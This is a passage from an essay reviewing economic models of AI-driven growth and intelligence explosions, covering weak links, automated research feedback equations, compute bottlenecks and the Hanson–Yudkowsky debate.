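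Aghion and colleagues add that full automation might not remove every limit. An AI may search for discoveries better than people do, but there are only so many to find. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly and face a physical limit on how efficiently they can turn heat into work. If a process like power generation is essential, the economy has a weak link even without human workers.

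### What past automation suggests

A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth has stayed near 2% a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones making this comparison. The steady growth rate fits an economy with weak links, as does the fall in the share of American business income paid for computers and related technology, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought enough more of it as its price fell to raise that share.

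Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much past growth came from automation. They assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, based on other studies. To estimate the share of tasks that machines do, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". By their estimate, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

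At an elasticity of 0.3, that pace of automation should have raised the effective productivity of labour by about 2.4% a year by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. The measured rise was 2.3%, which leaves almost nothing to attribute to people getting better at the tasks they still do. Total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that more capital and labour can't explain, was 1.2% a year. If people barely improved, that growth must have come from better machines. Since capital earned about 35% of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

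Jones and Tonetti then calculate that at least 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over another task. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did in 1950, but those tasks would have shrunk to almost nothing as a share of the economy. On this account, growth came from shifting tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve rapidly.

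The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgments. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, the gap between machines and people could be as small as 0.1 points a year, and the central finding would largely disappear. The estimated gap has also changed, from at least 5 points in a February abstract, posted by Marginal Revolution in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), to at least 3 points across industries in the March 2026 draft, though the two measures differ slightly.

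In their projections, Jones and Tonetti allow ideas to improve machines and machines to take over research as well as production. If machines throughout the economy keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks must always be done by people.

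Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. But Jones and Tonetti get enormously different results from two cases with the same elasticity, so how fast machines improve matters at least as much. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

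The slow case is also closer to a growth explosion than the 2.5% figure makes it look. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback in their model with a single number. Growth settles at a finite rate if this number is below one and explodes if it is above one. In their slow case it is 0.95, which implies that growth would eventually reach 19% a year, but only after a very long transition. Their approximate formula gives about 1.3 if the elasticity is 0.5 instead of 0.3. The prediction of slow growth over the next few decades is therefore much firmer than any prediction about long-run growth, but it still assumes that AI continues the historical pattern.

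### Automating production and automating research

In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek find that if machines could replace people in production but research went on as before, growth would rise sharply in almost any standard model, even if the machines never got better.

Today, a firm that keeps buying machines runs short of people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less. If machines can do the operators' jobs too, that limit disappears. Suppose each machine can build one more machine in a year, and the economy reinvests everything it makes. The number of machines then doubles each year, even without new inventions. If technology improves until each machine can build two more, the number triples the following year. This holds even if machines are imperfect replacements for workers, as long as the elasticity of substitution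 between capital and labour is above one.

Land and other natural resources would slow this down. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at no more than 5%, and assume an elasticity of substitution of one between resources and everything else. Growth then equals the growth rate of technology divided by one minus capital's share. If technology improves by 1% a year, and capital's share rises from 33% to 95% because machines do the work of people, growth rises from 1.5% to 20% a year. If resources are harder to replace than this, they will eventually hold output back. But since people use less than a five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, Trammell and Korinek expect a long period of fast growth first.

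Automating research alone has a weaker effect. They use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues which implies that research effort must rise eightfold each time technology doubles to keep technology growing at the same rate. Suppose AI does all the research but production still needs people. When technology doubles, output doubles, and the economy can fund about twice as many AI researchers, far fewer than the eightfold increase needed, so progress slows. With a population growing at 1% a year, automating research raises the long-run growth of technology only from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

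In the condition from Aghion and colleagues, this case has $b$ equal to one and $a$ equal to zero, so output becomes infinite only if $\varphi$ is positive. If machines also do more than two-thirds of production, the condition holds even when $\varphi$ is −2. Each doubling of technology then leads to more than eight times as much capital, because the extra output buys machines that produce still more output.

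Trammell and Korinek do think automated research would matter. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers. The number the chips could run has been doubling about every ten months. Progress could be very fast for a while, and AI researchers might use that time to invent the robots that automate production. The estimate also comes from the whole economy, and research on software may be different, as the next section discusses. But if research consists of experiments that must be done in sequence, even a huge number of researchers could raise growth only by a limited amount.

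Full automation might also arrive without any leap in AI. If somebody can build machines that do all human work at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. Trammell and Korinek conclude that very fast growth is likely at some point, whether or not current economic data suggest it is near.

### The case for explosive growth, and the objections

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. They think it is about as likely as not to happen this century if AI that can do most or all human work is built in that time. They offer three arguments, each of which assumes less than the one before.

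The first is the feedback between output and ideas. Using estimates close to Trammell and Korinek's, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth keeps accelerating if doubling everything the economy can accumulate, including AI workers, raises output by at least about 60%. In standard theory, doubling every input raises output by 100%, so the condition leaves considerable room for inputs that can't grow.

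The second argument is that growth could accelerate without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough for the economy to build a great many of them. Erdil and Besiroglu used hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs to calculate that an AI worker as productive as an average American would cost about $15,000. At that price, growth would exceed 30% if the economy saved about a fifth of its income, as Western countries have done in the past. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as they estimated, explosive growth looks unlikely at the prices they used. But hardware prices were halving every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and the rise in chip prices that so much demand would cause.

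The third argument rests on the one-off rise in output shown in the earlier table. A hundredfold rise within fifteen years would count as explosive growth even if people still did a tenth of tasks.

They then go through nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth. They call four "very unlikely" to do so: that research is too hard, that people insist on human service, that earlier technologies didn't speed up growth, and that physical limits are near. They answer the argument from earlier technologies by saying that labour is the one major input an economy can't produce more of by investing, and that none of those technologies changed that. The same answer applies to Jones's point about desktop computers.

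The other five are merely "unlikely" to prevent it. One of these, that official statistics might fail to record the growth, would not stop it from happening. The remaining four are more serious.

Governments might restrict AI, but Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the economic and military rewards for breaking ranks would be enormous. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from leaving the country from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial technology at home, but smugglers defeated the bans. This is a fair precedent for one country guarding its lead, but a weaker one for several governments restricting a technology they all fear.

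Inputs such as land, energy or factories might run short. Erdil and Besiroglu crudely estimate from history a 40% chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They then lower this estimate because energy use could rise about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold, and because China has kept up growth of around 10% a year for long periods.

Automation might also be slow. Even a ten-thousandfold rise in output would not count as explosive growth if it took eighty years. Erdil and Besiroglu think thirty to forty years is the longest plausible delay between AI's first large effects and full automation. They add that when the elasticity is below one, automating tasks at a constant pace produces slow growth at first and very fast growth at the end, because the last tasks to be automated limit total output until then.

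Finally, people may be unable to make AI systems behave reliably and so have to keep supervising them. If a quarter of tasks stayed with people, and the elasticity were one-third, output could rise only eightfold. Over ten years, that is 23% a year, which is below the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider both assumptions pessimistic but concede that the combination could block explosive growth.

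### What the models take as given

Much of Erdil and Besiroglu's disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is over the elasticity of substitution. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates for capital and labour, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti argue that these estimates overstate the elasticity between tasks, because firms give machines new tasks when machines get cheaper, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks are. This argument is sound, so the true elasticity is probably lower than Erdil and Besiroglu assume, but the argument doesn't establish how much lower. If a tenth of tasks are left to automate and workers are free to move, an elasticity of 0.3 allows output to rise 27-fold, while 0.7 allows it to rise more than 2,000-fold. The estimates also all come from economies in which people did much of the work, and nobody knows whether they would hold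 once machines did nearly all of it.

The models also can't identify which human tasks will be automated last. Jones and Tonetti suggest calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building, and running a kindergarten. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the scarce input will be people's capacity to check what AI systems have done. Trammell and Korinek doubt that new kinds of work can protect people forever, because people have a limited set of abilities, and machines that match all of them could do the new jobs too. But their argument doesn't include a date when machines will match those abilities, and growth theory can't provide one. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative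 AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) have to assume paths of AI capability to work out how AI might affect the American economy by 2030.

More economic data may not settle the matter either. Jones and Tonetti ran their slow case three times, with different assumptions: machines eventually do every task, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, or 3% of tasks stay human forever. All three paths look the same for the first 75 years, but growth eventually explodes in the first run and falls to about 0.5% a year in the last.

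## The case for modelling AI research before the wider economy

In Trammell and Korinek's model, automating research alone achieves little, because research effort must rise eightfold with each doubling of technology to keep progress steady. Researchers who model AI development separately from the wider economy think AI software may be different. Each doubling of the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If the next doubling takes less than twice the research effort, the AI researchers could supply that effort themselves, and progress would speed up.

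There are also practical reasons to expect automation to reach AI companies early. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that AI research is mostly digital work with clear measures of success, and that the companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. They can use better software in further research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. If AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin inside one company before it had a visible effect on the national accounts.

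### The feedback equation and its date

The models start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $L$ is research labour and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most one, because people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of their work. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling the staff raises the pace of progress by only 41%. The number $\beta$ measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. If the staff is fixed and $\beta$ is positive, the growth rate keeps falling indefinitely.

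Now suppose AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour is the available computing power $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so $L = CA$. As Ord shows, putting this into the equation gives

$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Even if nobody adds another chip, growth accelerates without limit when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. The date at which $A$ becomes infinite is

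$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{(\lambda-\beta)\,g_0}$$

where $g_0$ is the growth rate at the start. The formula is this simple because the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year. At a continuously compounded 100% a year, efficiency doubles in 8.3 months. If $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ by 0.1, the doubling time shrinks by 0.83 months a year and reaches zero in ten years. If the excess is 0.5, it takes two.

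| $\lambda-\beta$ | Efficiency after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.6 times | 6.2 times | 58 times | never |
| 0 | 2.7 times | 7.4 times | 148 times | never |
| 0.1 | 2.9 times | 9.3 times | 1,024 times | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 4.0 times | infinite | – | 2 years |

After one year, a process that will slow down forever and one that will become infinite in ten years differ by about a tenth. Nobody can measure AI efficiency precisely enough to distinguish them. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of its recent growth ranging from 1.5 to 10 times a year.

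Researchers usually estimate the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ instead of the difference, because when progress is steady the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A ratio above one means progress would accelerate once AI did all the research. Tadepalli collects published estimates for several kinds of software. In the table below, the first row gives the ratio implied by Trammell and Korinek's figure, and the last column converts each ratio into the research effort needed to keep growth steady when efficiency doubles.

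| Field | Ratio $\lambda/\beta$ | Range | Effort needed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.33 | – | 8 times |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 2.3 times |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 1.8 times |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.7 times |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are the main evidence for treating AI research as a special case. Ideas seem to get harder to find much more slowly in software than in general. But only the range for language models lies entirely above one, and it is based on a short period in which computing power also grew fast.

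The ratio also does not determine the date. A ratio of 1.2 is consistent with $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, which gives the ten-year case in the earlier table, and with $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.25$, which gives twenty years.

### Feedback through chips and output

The equation above holds hardware fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) lets it grow too. In the paper's model, progress in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

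Sectors that could not accelerate alone may do so together. Suppose a 1% advance in either software or chips speeds up further progress in that sector by 0.8% and progress in the other by 0.3%. Growth in either sector alone would slow, because 0.8 is less than one. When both advance by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, and growth accelerates.

In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research, with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. If AI takes over an equal share of human tasks in every sector, 13% is enough for explosive growth, and 8% is enough to double steady growth. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, because diminishing returns have been much weaker in chip research.

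Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the 13% figure assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, which rules out weak links. They consider weak links important, but find that growth can explode despite them if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They add that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity.

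The historical record is another reason to distrust the 13% threshold. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 13% of the remaining human tasks every eight years since 1950, yet growth has not exploded. Much of that automation was in production, where it has less effect on growth, but the 13% includes production too. The result about where automation matters most is probably more reliable than the threshold.

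Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each kind of feedback could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgments, and they apply only once AI research is automated. Feedback through chip technology and chip production is slower than software feedback because it depends on laboratories and factories. If software feedback failed to sustain acceleration, acceleration could still come later, through an investment boom that everyone would see.

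### How much a better model helps research

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI helps with the next one. They estimate that each improvement can produce the next without outside help if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by 15%. In past models, a one-point gain has taken about 15% more training compute, and they assume that 15% more efficient software would have the same effect. Efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so a 15% gain in efficiency has taken about 15% more effort, which a 15% gain in research productivity would supply.

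The 9% estimate of the actual gain comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point. Faster engineers also speed up only part of research, since experiments still need computing power.

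Two considerations suggest that the threshold is closer than it looks. First, the 9% is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If productivity rose by 40% over the first eight points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last eight, each of those last eight points would have raised it by about 14%. Second, the threshold depends on the ratio in the earlier table, which Cunningham and colleagues set to one. With the language-model estimate of 1.89, the threshold would be about 8%, and AI progress would already have passed it.

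Their conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining is therefore plausible but uncertain. AI companies could make it much firmer by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. No figures for the last are public, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

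### Acceleration that stays narrow or runs out

Only capabilities that help to improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, feed back into AI research. Broad capabilities, which raise economic output, can also accelerate, but only if efficiency gains keep translating into them at about the same rate as before. That could fail if, for example, a skill depends on data that more efficient software can't supply.

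On this view, an explosion would first appear in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, while fields with results that are harder to check lagged behind. National income would then be a poor early warning. But the gap might close suddenly if an AI being optimized only for benchmark scores discovered a much better way to learn from few examples, and so became good at many other things.

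Acceleration within AI research may also be temporary. Suppose that two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, the total would fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with ideas that take little computing power to test, such as ways to make an existing model run faster, and less with new model architectures, which take much more.

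Tadepalli's distinction between the tasks AI can perform and the work it gets out of each unit of computing power leads to two separate conditions for an explosion:

$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\,\beta} > 1$$

When AI technology improves by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by $\eta$ per cent and the share of research tasks that still need people shrinks by $\mu$ per cent. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks is $\sigma$. The first condition requires the supply of AI labour to grow fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. The second requires the human tasks to disappear fast enough that they don't hold back the rest of the research. They can disappear more slowly if $\sigma$ is high, because other tasks then substitute for them easily.

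Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency, giving most attention to the rate of decline in the computing power needed to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. Efficiency has grown slightly faster than the number of researchers, which puts the left side of the first condition at 1.07.

The capability estimate uses METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. This makes the left side of the second condition 3.45.

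Both conditions hold at these central values, but the ranges are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli draws the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of cases, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth leads to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

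Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which Tadepalli considers the more robust finding. That finding depends on the assumption that a task is hard for AI only because it is long. The test tasks have clear goals, but deciding which problem is worth a year's work may be hard for reasons other than length. If so, 3.45 understates how far the second condition is from being met.

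### Experiments and training runs

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments use. Researchers test ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

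Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power. In their baseline model the two are good substitutes, so AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. When they allowed for useful experiments having to grow along with the largest training runs, the estimated elasticity of substitution fell to about zero, which means that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. They had little data, and the answer depends on whether ideas tested on small models also work on large ones.

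Small tests are sometimes informative, and better research methods might make them more so. But another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 at small scale. Some apparent progress in software may therefore have depended on growing computing power, and would stop if the supply of chips did. An explosion driven by software alone would then be much less likely than the equation implies.

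AI progress could still be fast in that case. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that better chips, higher spending and better algorithms together multiply effective computing power by about ten each year. They think growth could be faster than exponential but say that nobody knows when bottlenecks would start to slow it.

The time each improvement takes is a separate limit. A large training run can take three months or more, which the feedback equation leaves out because it treats improvement as continuous. Ord replaces the equation with a series of rounds, each of which takes some time to complete. Capability reaches infinity by a fixed date, a singularity, only if the gains from all the rounds add up without limit and the times they take add up to a finite total. The first condition is easy to meet, since the gains can even shrink from round to round,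 but the second is hard because the rounds must shorten quickly enough. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, and there is no singularity however large the gains.

In Solomonoff's example, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and capability reaches infinity at the end of year four. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four still take two years, one year, six months and three months. After that, capability doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold each year. By the end of year four, it has risen 32-fold.

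Growth can also keep speeding up forever without reaching infinity in finite time. If the pace of improvement is proportional to $A\log A$, for instance, $A$ grows as an exponential of an exponential. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. An analyst using the standard equation would fit a hyperbola to those figures and predict a date for the singularity, but if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, there would be no singularity. An analyst can't tell from measurements over a limited period whether a singularity lies ahead without already knowing the form of the equation.

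Ord thinks a plausible path is that growth rises as AI shortens each round, settles at a fast exponential rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. His argument removes the basis for most predicted singularity dates, but progress could still be very fast. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

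### AI research by AI in 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures the share of work AI completed, not how much faster research became. Tadepalli's equations imply that even if AI did that 26% instantly and for free, research could go at most 1.35 times as fast if the tasks can't substitute for each other at all, and about 2.2 times as fast at the elasticity of substitution Tadepalli uses. Those limits leave out the help that AI gives people with the other 74%. They would also rise steeply if automation continued. If AI did 90% of the work, the lower of these limits would be a tenfold speed-up.

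Evidence on research judgment is more directly relevant to the shortage of computing power, because an AI that learns as much from half the experiments effectively doubles the supply of chips for research. Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. But a win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning decisions were, so nobody can convert it into computing power saved.

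Results on whole research tasks are mixed. On optimisation problems, recent models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Even GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Among the studies Cunningham and colleagues cite, Si and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly relative to human ones, while Trehan and Chopra (2026) found that AI systems doing research on their own had weaknesses in both taste and execution. Models that do well on benchmarks also don't always make real work more productive.

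If AI stays much better at optimisation than at the rest of research, growth spurts are more likely than sustained acceleration. But the gap may not last. In 2023 the best systems could complete only AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, and they now complete some that take hours or days. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* tentatively extrapolates that AI will complete months-long projects by mid-2028.

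## The case that models fitted to human economies will mislead

Yudkowsky points out at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the machine workers in Hanson's 1998 model are cheaper than people but no smarter. The model can give a doubling time for an economy full of copied workers, but it can't show what a mind better than any human's would do, or whether that mind could invent a better one still. Yudkowsky doesn't think adding another variable would fix this. People with much the same brains produced every growth trend economists have on record, and those trends may stop holding once something else does the thinking.

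### Why old trends might break

The economist Robert Lucas made the general form of this argument, now called the Lucas critique, in 1976. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relation known as the Phillips curve, which suggested that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the data came from years when the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped trying, employers and workers came to expect inflation and planned for it. The relation shifted, and the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together. Lucas concluded that anyone predicting the effect of a new policy should model what the policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

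Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had a chart that extended the trend unchanged past the point where a thousand-dollar computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky once asked him why chips would keep improving at the old pace if minds like that were designing them. Kurzweil, answering on the spot, seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the designers got smarter. Yudkowsky sees no reason for the two rates to match. He argues that Moore's law describes what engineers achieved, so faster engineers should achieve it sooner.

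Suppose that engineers who think at a constant speed double the speed of computers every 18 months, and that the engineers then start running on the computers they design. As in Solomonoff's toy model, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the total comes to 36 months. To write this as an equation, let $y$ be the time the engineers experience and $t$ the time on the calendar. Computer speed grows as $e^{y}$, and the engineers' experience of time speeds up with it:

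$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^{y} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{speed} = \frac{1}{c-t}$$

Speed becomes infinite when $t$ reaches $c$, which happens after 26 months if the doubling time is 18 months. This is earlier than in the step-by-step version because the engineers benefit from each small improvement immediately.

Yudkowsky doesn't believe the number itself, only that research should go a good deal faster when researchers can speed up their own thinking. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thinks minds a million times faster than ours are physically possible. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he finds it absurd to think it would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. Factories and experiments would still take time, though, so the argument is a good reason to expect progress faster than the trend, but it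 doesn't show how much faster.

The same objection applies to the assumption in Hanson's model that computer prices would keep halving every two years even after machines did nearly all the work, including designing computers. If machine researchers made prices halve every year, his formula would give growth of 86% a year instead of 45%.

Yudkowsky raised the problem in 2008, in an exchange of blog posts that became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson replied that one version of his model does let computers get cheaper with experience. He added that economists' simplest models use a single quantity of labour, which covers the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. Yudkowsky answered that these aren't interchangeable, because a hundred times as many programmers achieve much less than the original number given a hundred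 times as long. He argued that anyone with computers a hundred times faster could choose between more researchers and faster ones, and so would gain at least as much as from speed alone. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately.

### Three possible returns on thinking

Yudkowsky wants to model the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further improvement AI systems get from each improvement in the size, speed or design of their minds.

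He calls this number $k$, after a number in nuclear physics. In the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so $k$ was just above one. The reaction doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. It was slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the same $k$ can produce slow or very fast growth, depending on how long each round takes.

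If $k$ is well below one, self-improvement stalls. Performance might rise only with the logarithm of effort, as it does in many search problems. A million units of work would then produce about 13.8 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 13.8 would raise the total improvement by roughly one part in a million. Engineers might then build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it would hardly be worthwhile, because millions of copies would accomplish little more than one.

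With $k$ slightly above one, growth stays roughly exponential and speeds up gradually. World output has grown roughly exponentially for decades, in an economy full of intelligent people who reinvest what they make. On this view, switching from brains to chips changes the growth rate but not the type of growth, and no single AI matters much compared with an economy of billions of people. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.

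Yudkowsky expects $k$ to be well above one and the rounds to be short. An AI would start by rewriting its own software or getting hold of computers that already exist, and it could go through many improvements before anyone had time to build a chip factory. Farming, science and computers all sped up growth even though nobody could use the gains to make their brain larger or faster. An AI could use its gains this way, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history.

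He supports this with the history of human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each gain in intelligence doesn't seem to have been much harder to evolve than the last. Hanson objected in the debate that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and that this is far too little to rule out diminishing returns. The objection is fair, because one line of apes is a small sample and natural selection did not use its earlier results to redesign itself.

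Chess gives somewhat better evidence about software. The program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, while using about a fifth of the computing power. Better programs can evidently achieve a lot without new hardware. But people wrote them, so chess can't show how much an AI would gain by improving itself. Later models of AI research use data on software to estimate something like $k$, and their ranges include both acceleration and slowdown. Yudkowsky himself claimed to make only vague qualitative predictions, and he said that probably nobody can know the date of an intelligence explosion in advance.

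Yudkowsky is more confident about how an AI would use extra computing power. It could run more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed ones, and he thinks more minds would help least, since no number of chimpanzees can replace a human scientist. Hanson, who read a draft, replied that he did not think these effects negligible but had left them out of his formal model because nobody can build a model that includes every important factor. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought the omission predictably made the model underestimate growth.

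If Yudkowsky's criticism is right, Hanson's growth rates are too low, but his claim that copyable workers would greatly speed up growth still holds. His claims about who receives the income are less certain, because they depend on what agents smarter than people would choose to do.

### Hanson's defence of tested ideas

Hanson answers that everyone who reasons about the future leaves out detail, and that the remaining ideas should be judged by whether they suit the purpose. In his example, a hammer's weight and volume matter to a carpenter who has to carry it around, while its texture and colour matter to someone who wants to hang it on a wall. Yudkowsky had called comparisons with farming and industry superficial. Hanson replied that a self-improving AI would be a system whose capacity grows mainly with its knowledge, and that economists have long studied such systems. In a comment on Yudkowsky's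 *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), he added that thousands of researchers had tested economists' concepts over decades.

New theories of self-improving minds are easy to invent, so Hanson wants them tested first on familiar cases, where their mistakes would show. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote of the distant future. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, he says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they skip this testing. He suggests trying abstract claims on concrete examples and checking whether different abstractions that cover the same case agree.

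He also replied to Yudkowsky's argument that most growth curves for a self-improving AI either stall or shoot upward. Suppose a start-up finds that half of all possible models of demand for its product predict billions in profit. An investor should still refuse to invest, because very few companies of that size ever earn billions. Being able to write down many explosive models is weak evidence that an explosion will happen.

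Yudkowsky doubts that familiar cases can show which theory is right, because several theories usually fit them equally well. Moore's law could relate computing power to time, to the money that chip makers invest, or to the thinking that engineers do. All of these rose together for fifty years, so the data could not show which relation was correct. The three versions make very different predictions once the engineers are AIs running on the chips they design.

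Fitting the data doesn't always test a growth model's mechanism, either. In one well-known theory, new ideas come from combining old ones. If researchers combine them three at a time, 100 ideas give 161,700 possible combinations. Yudkowsky points out that the theory's results depend only on there being more ideas than people to explore them. Any other theory in which that is true would fit the data just as well, so the fit is no evidence about where ideas come from.

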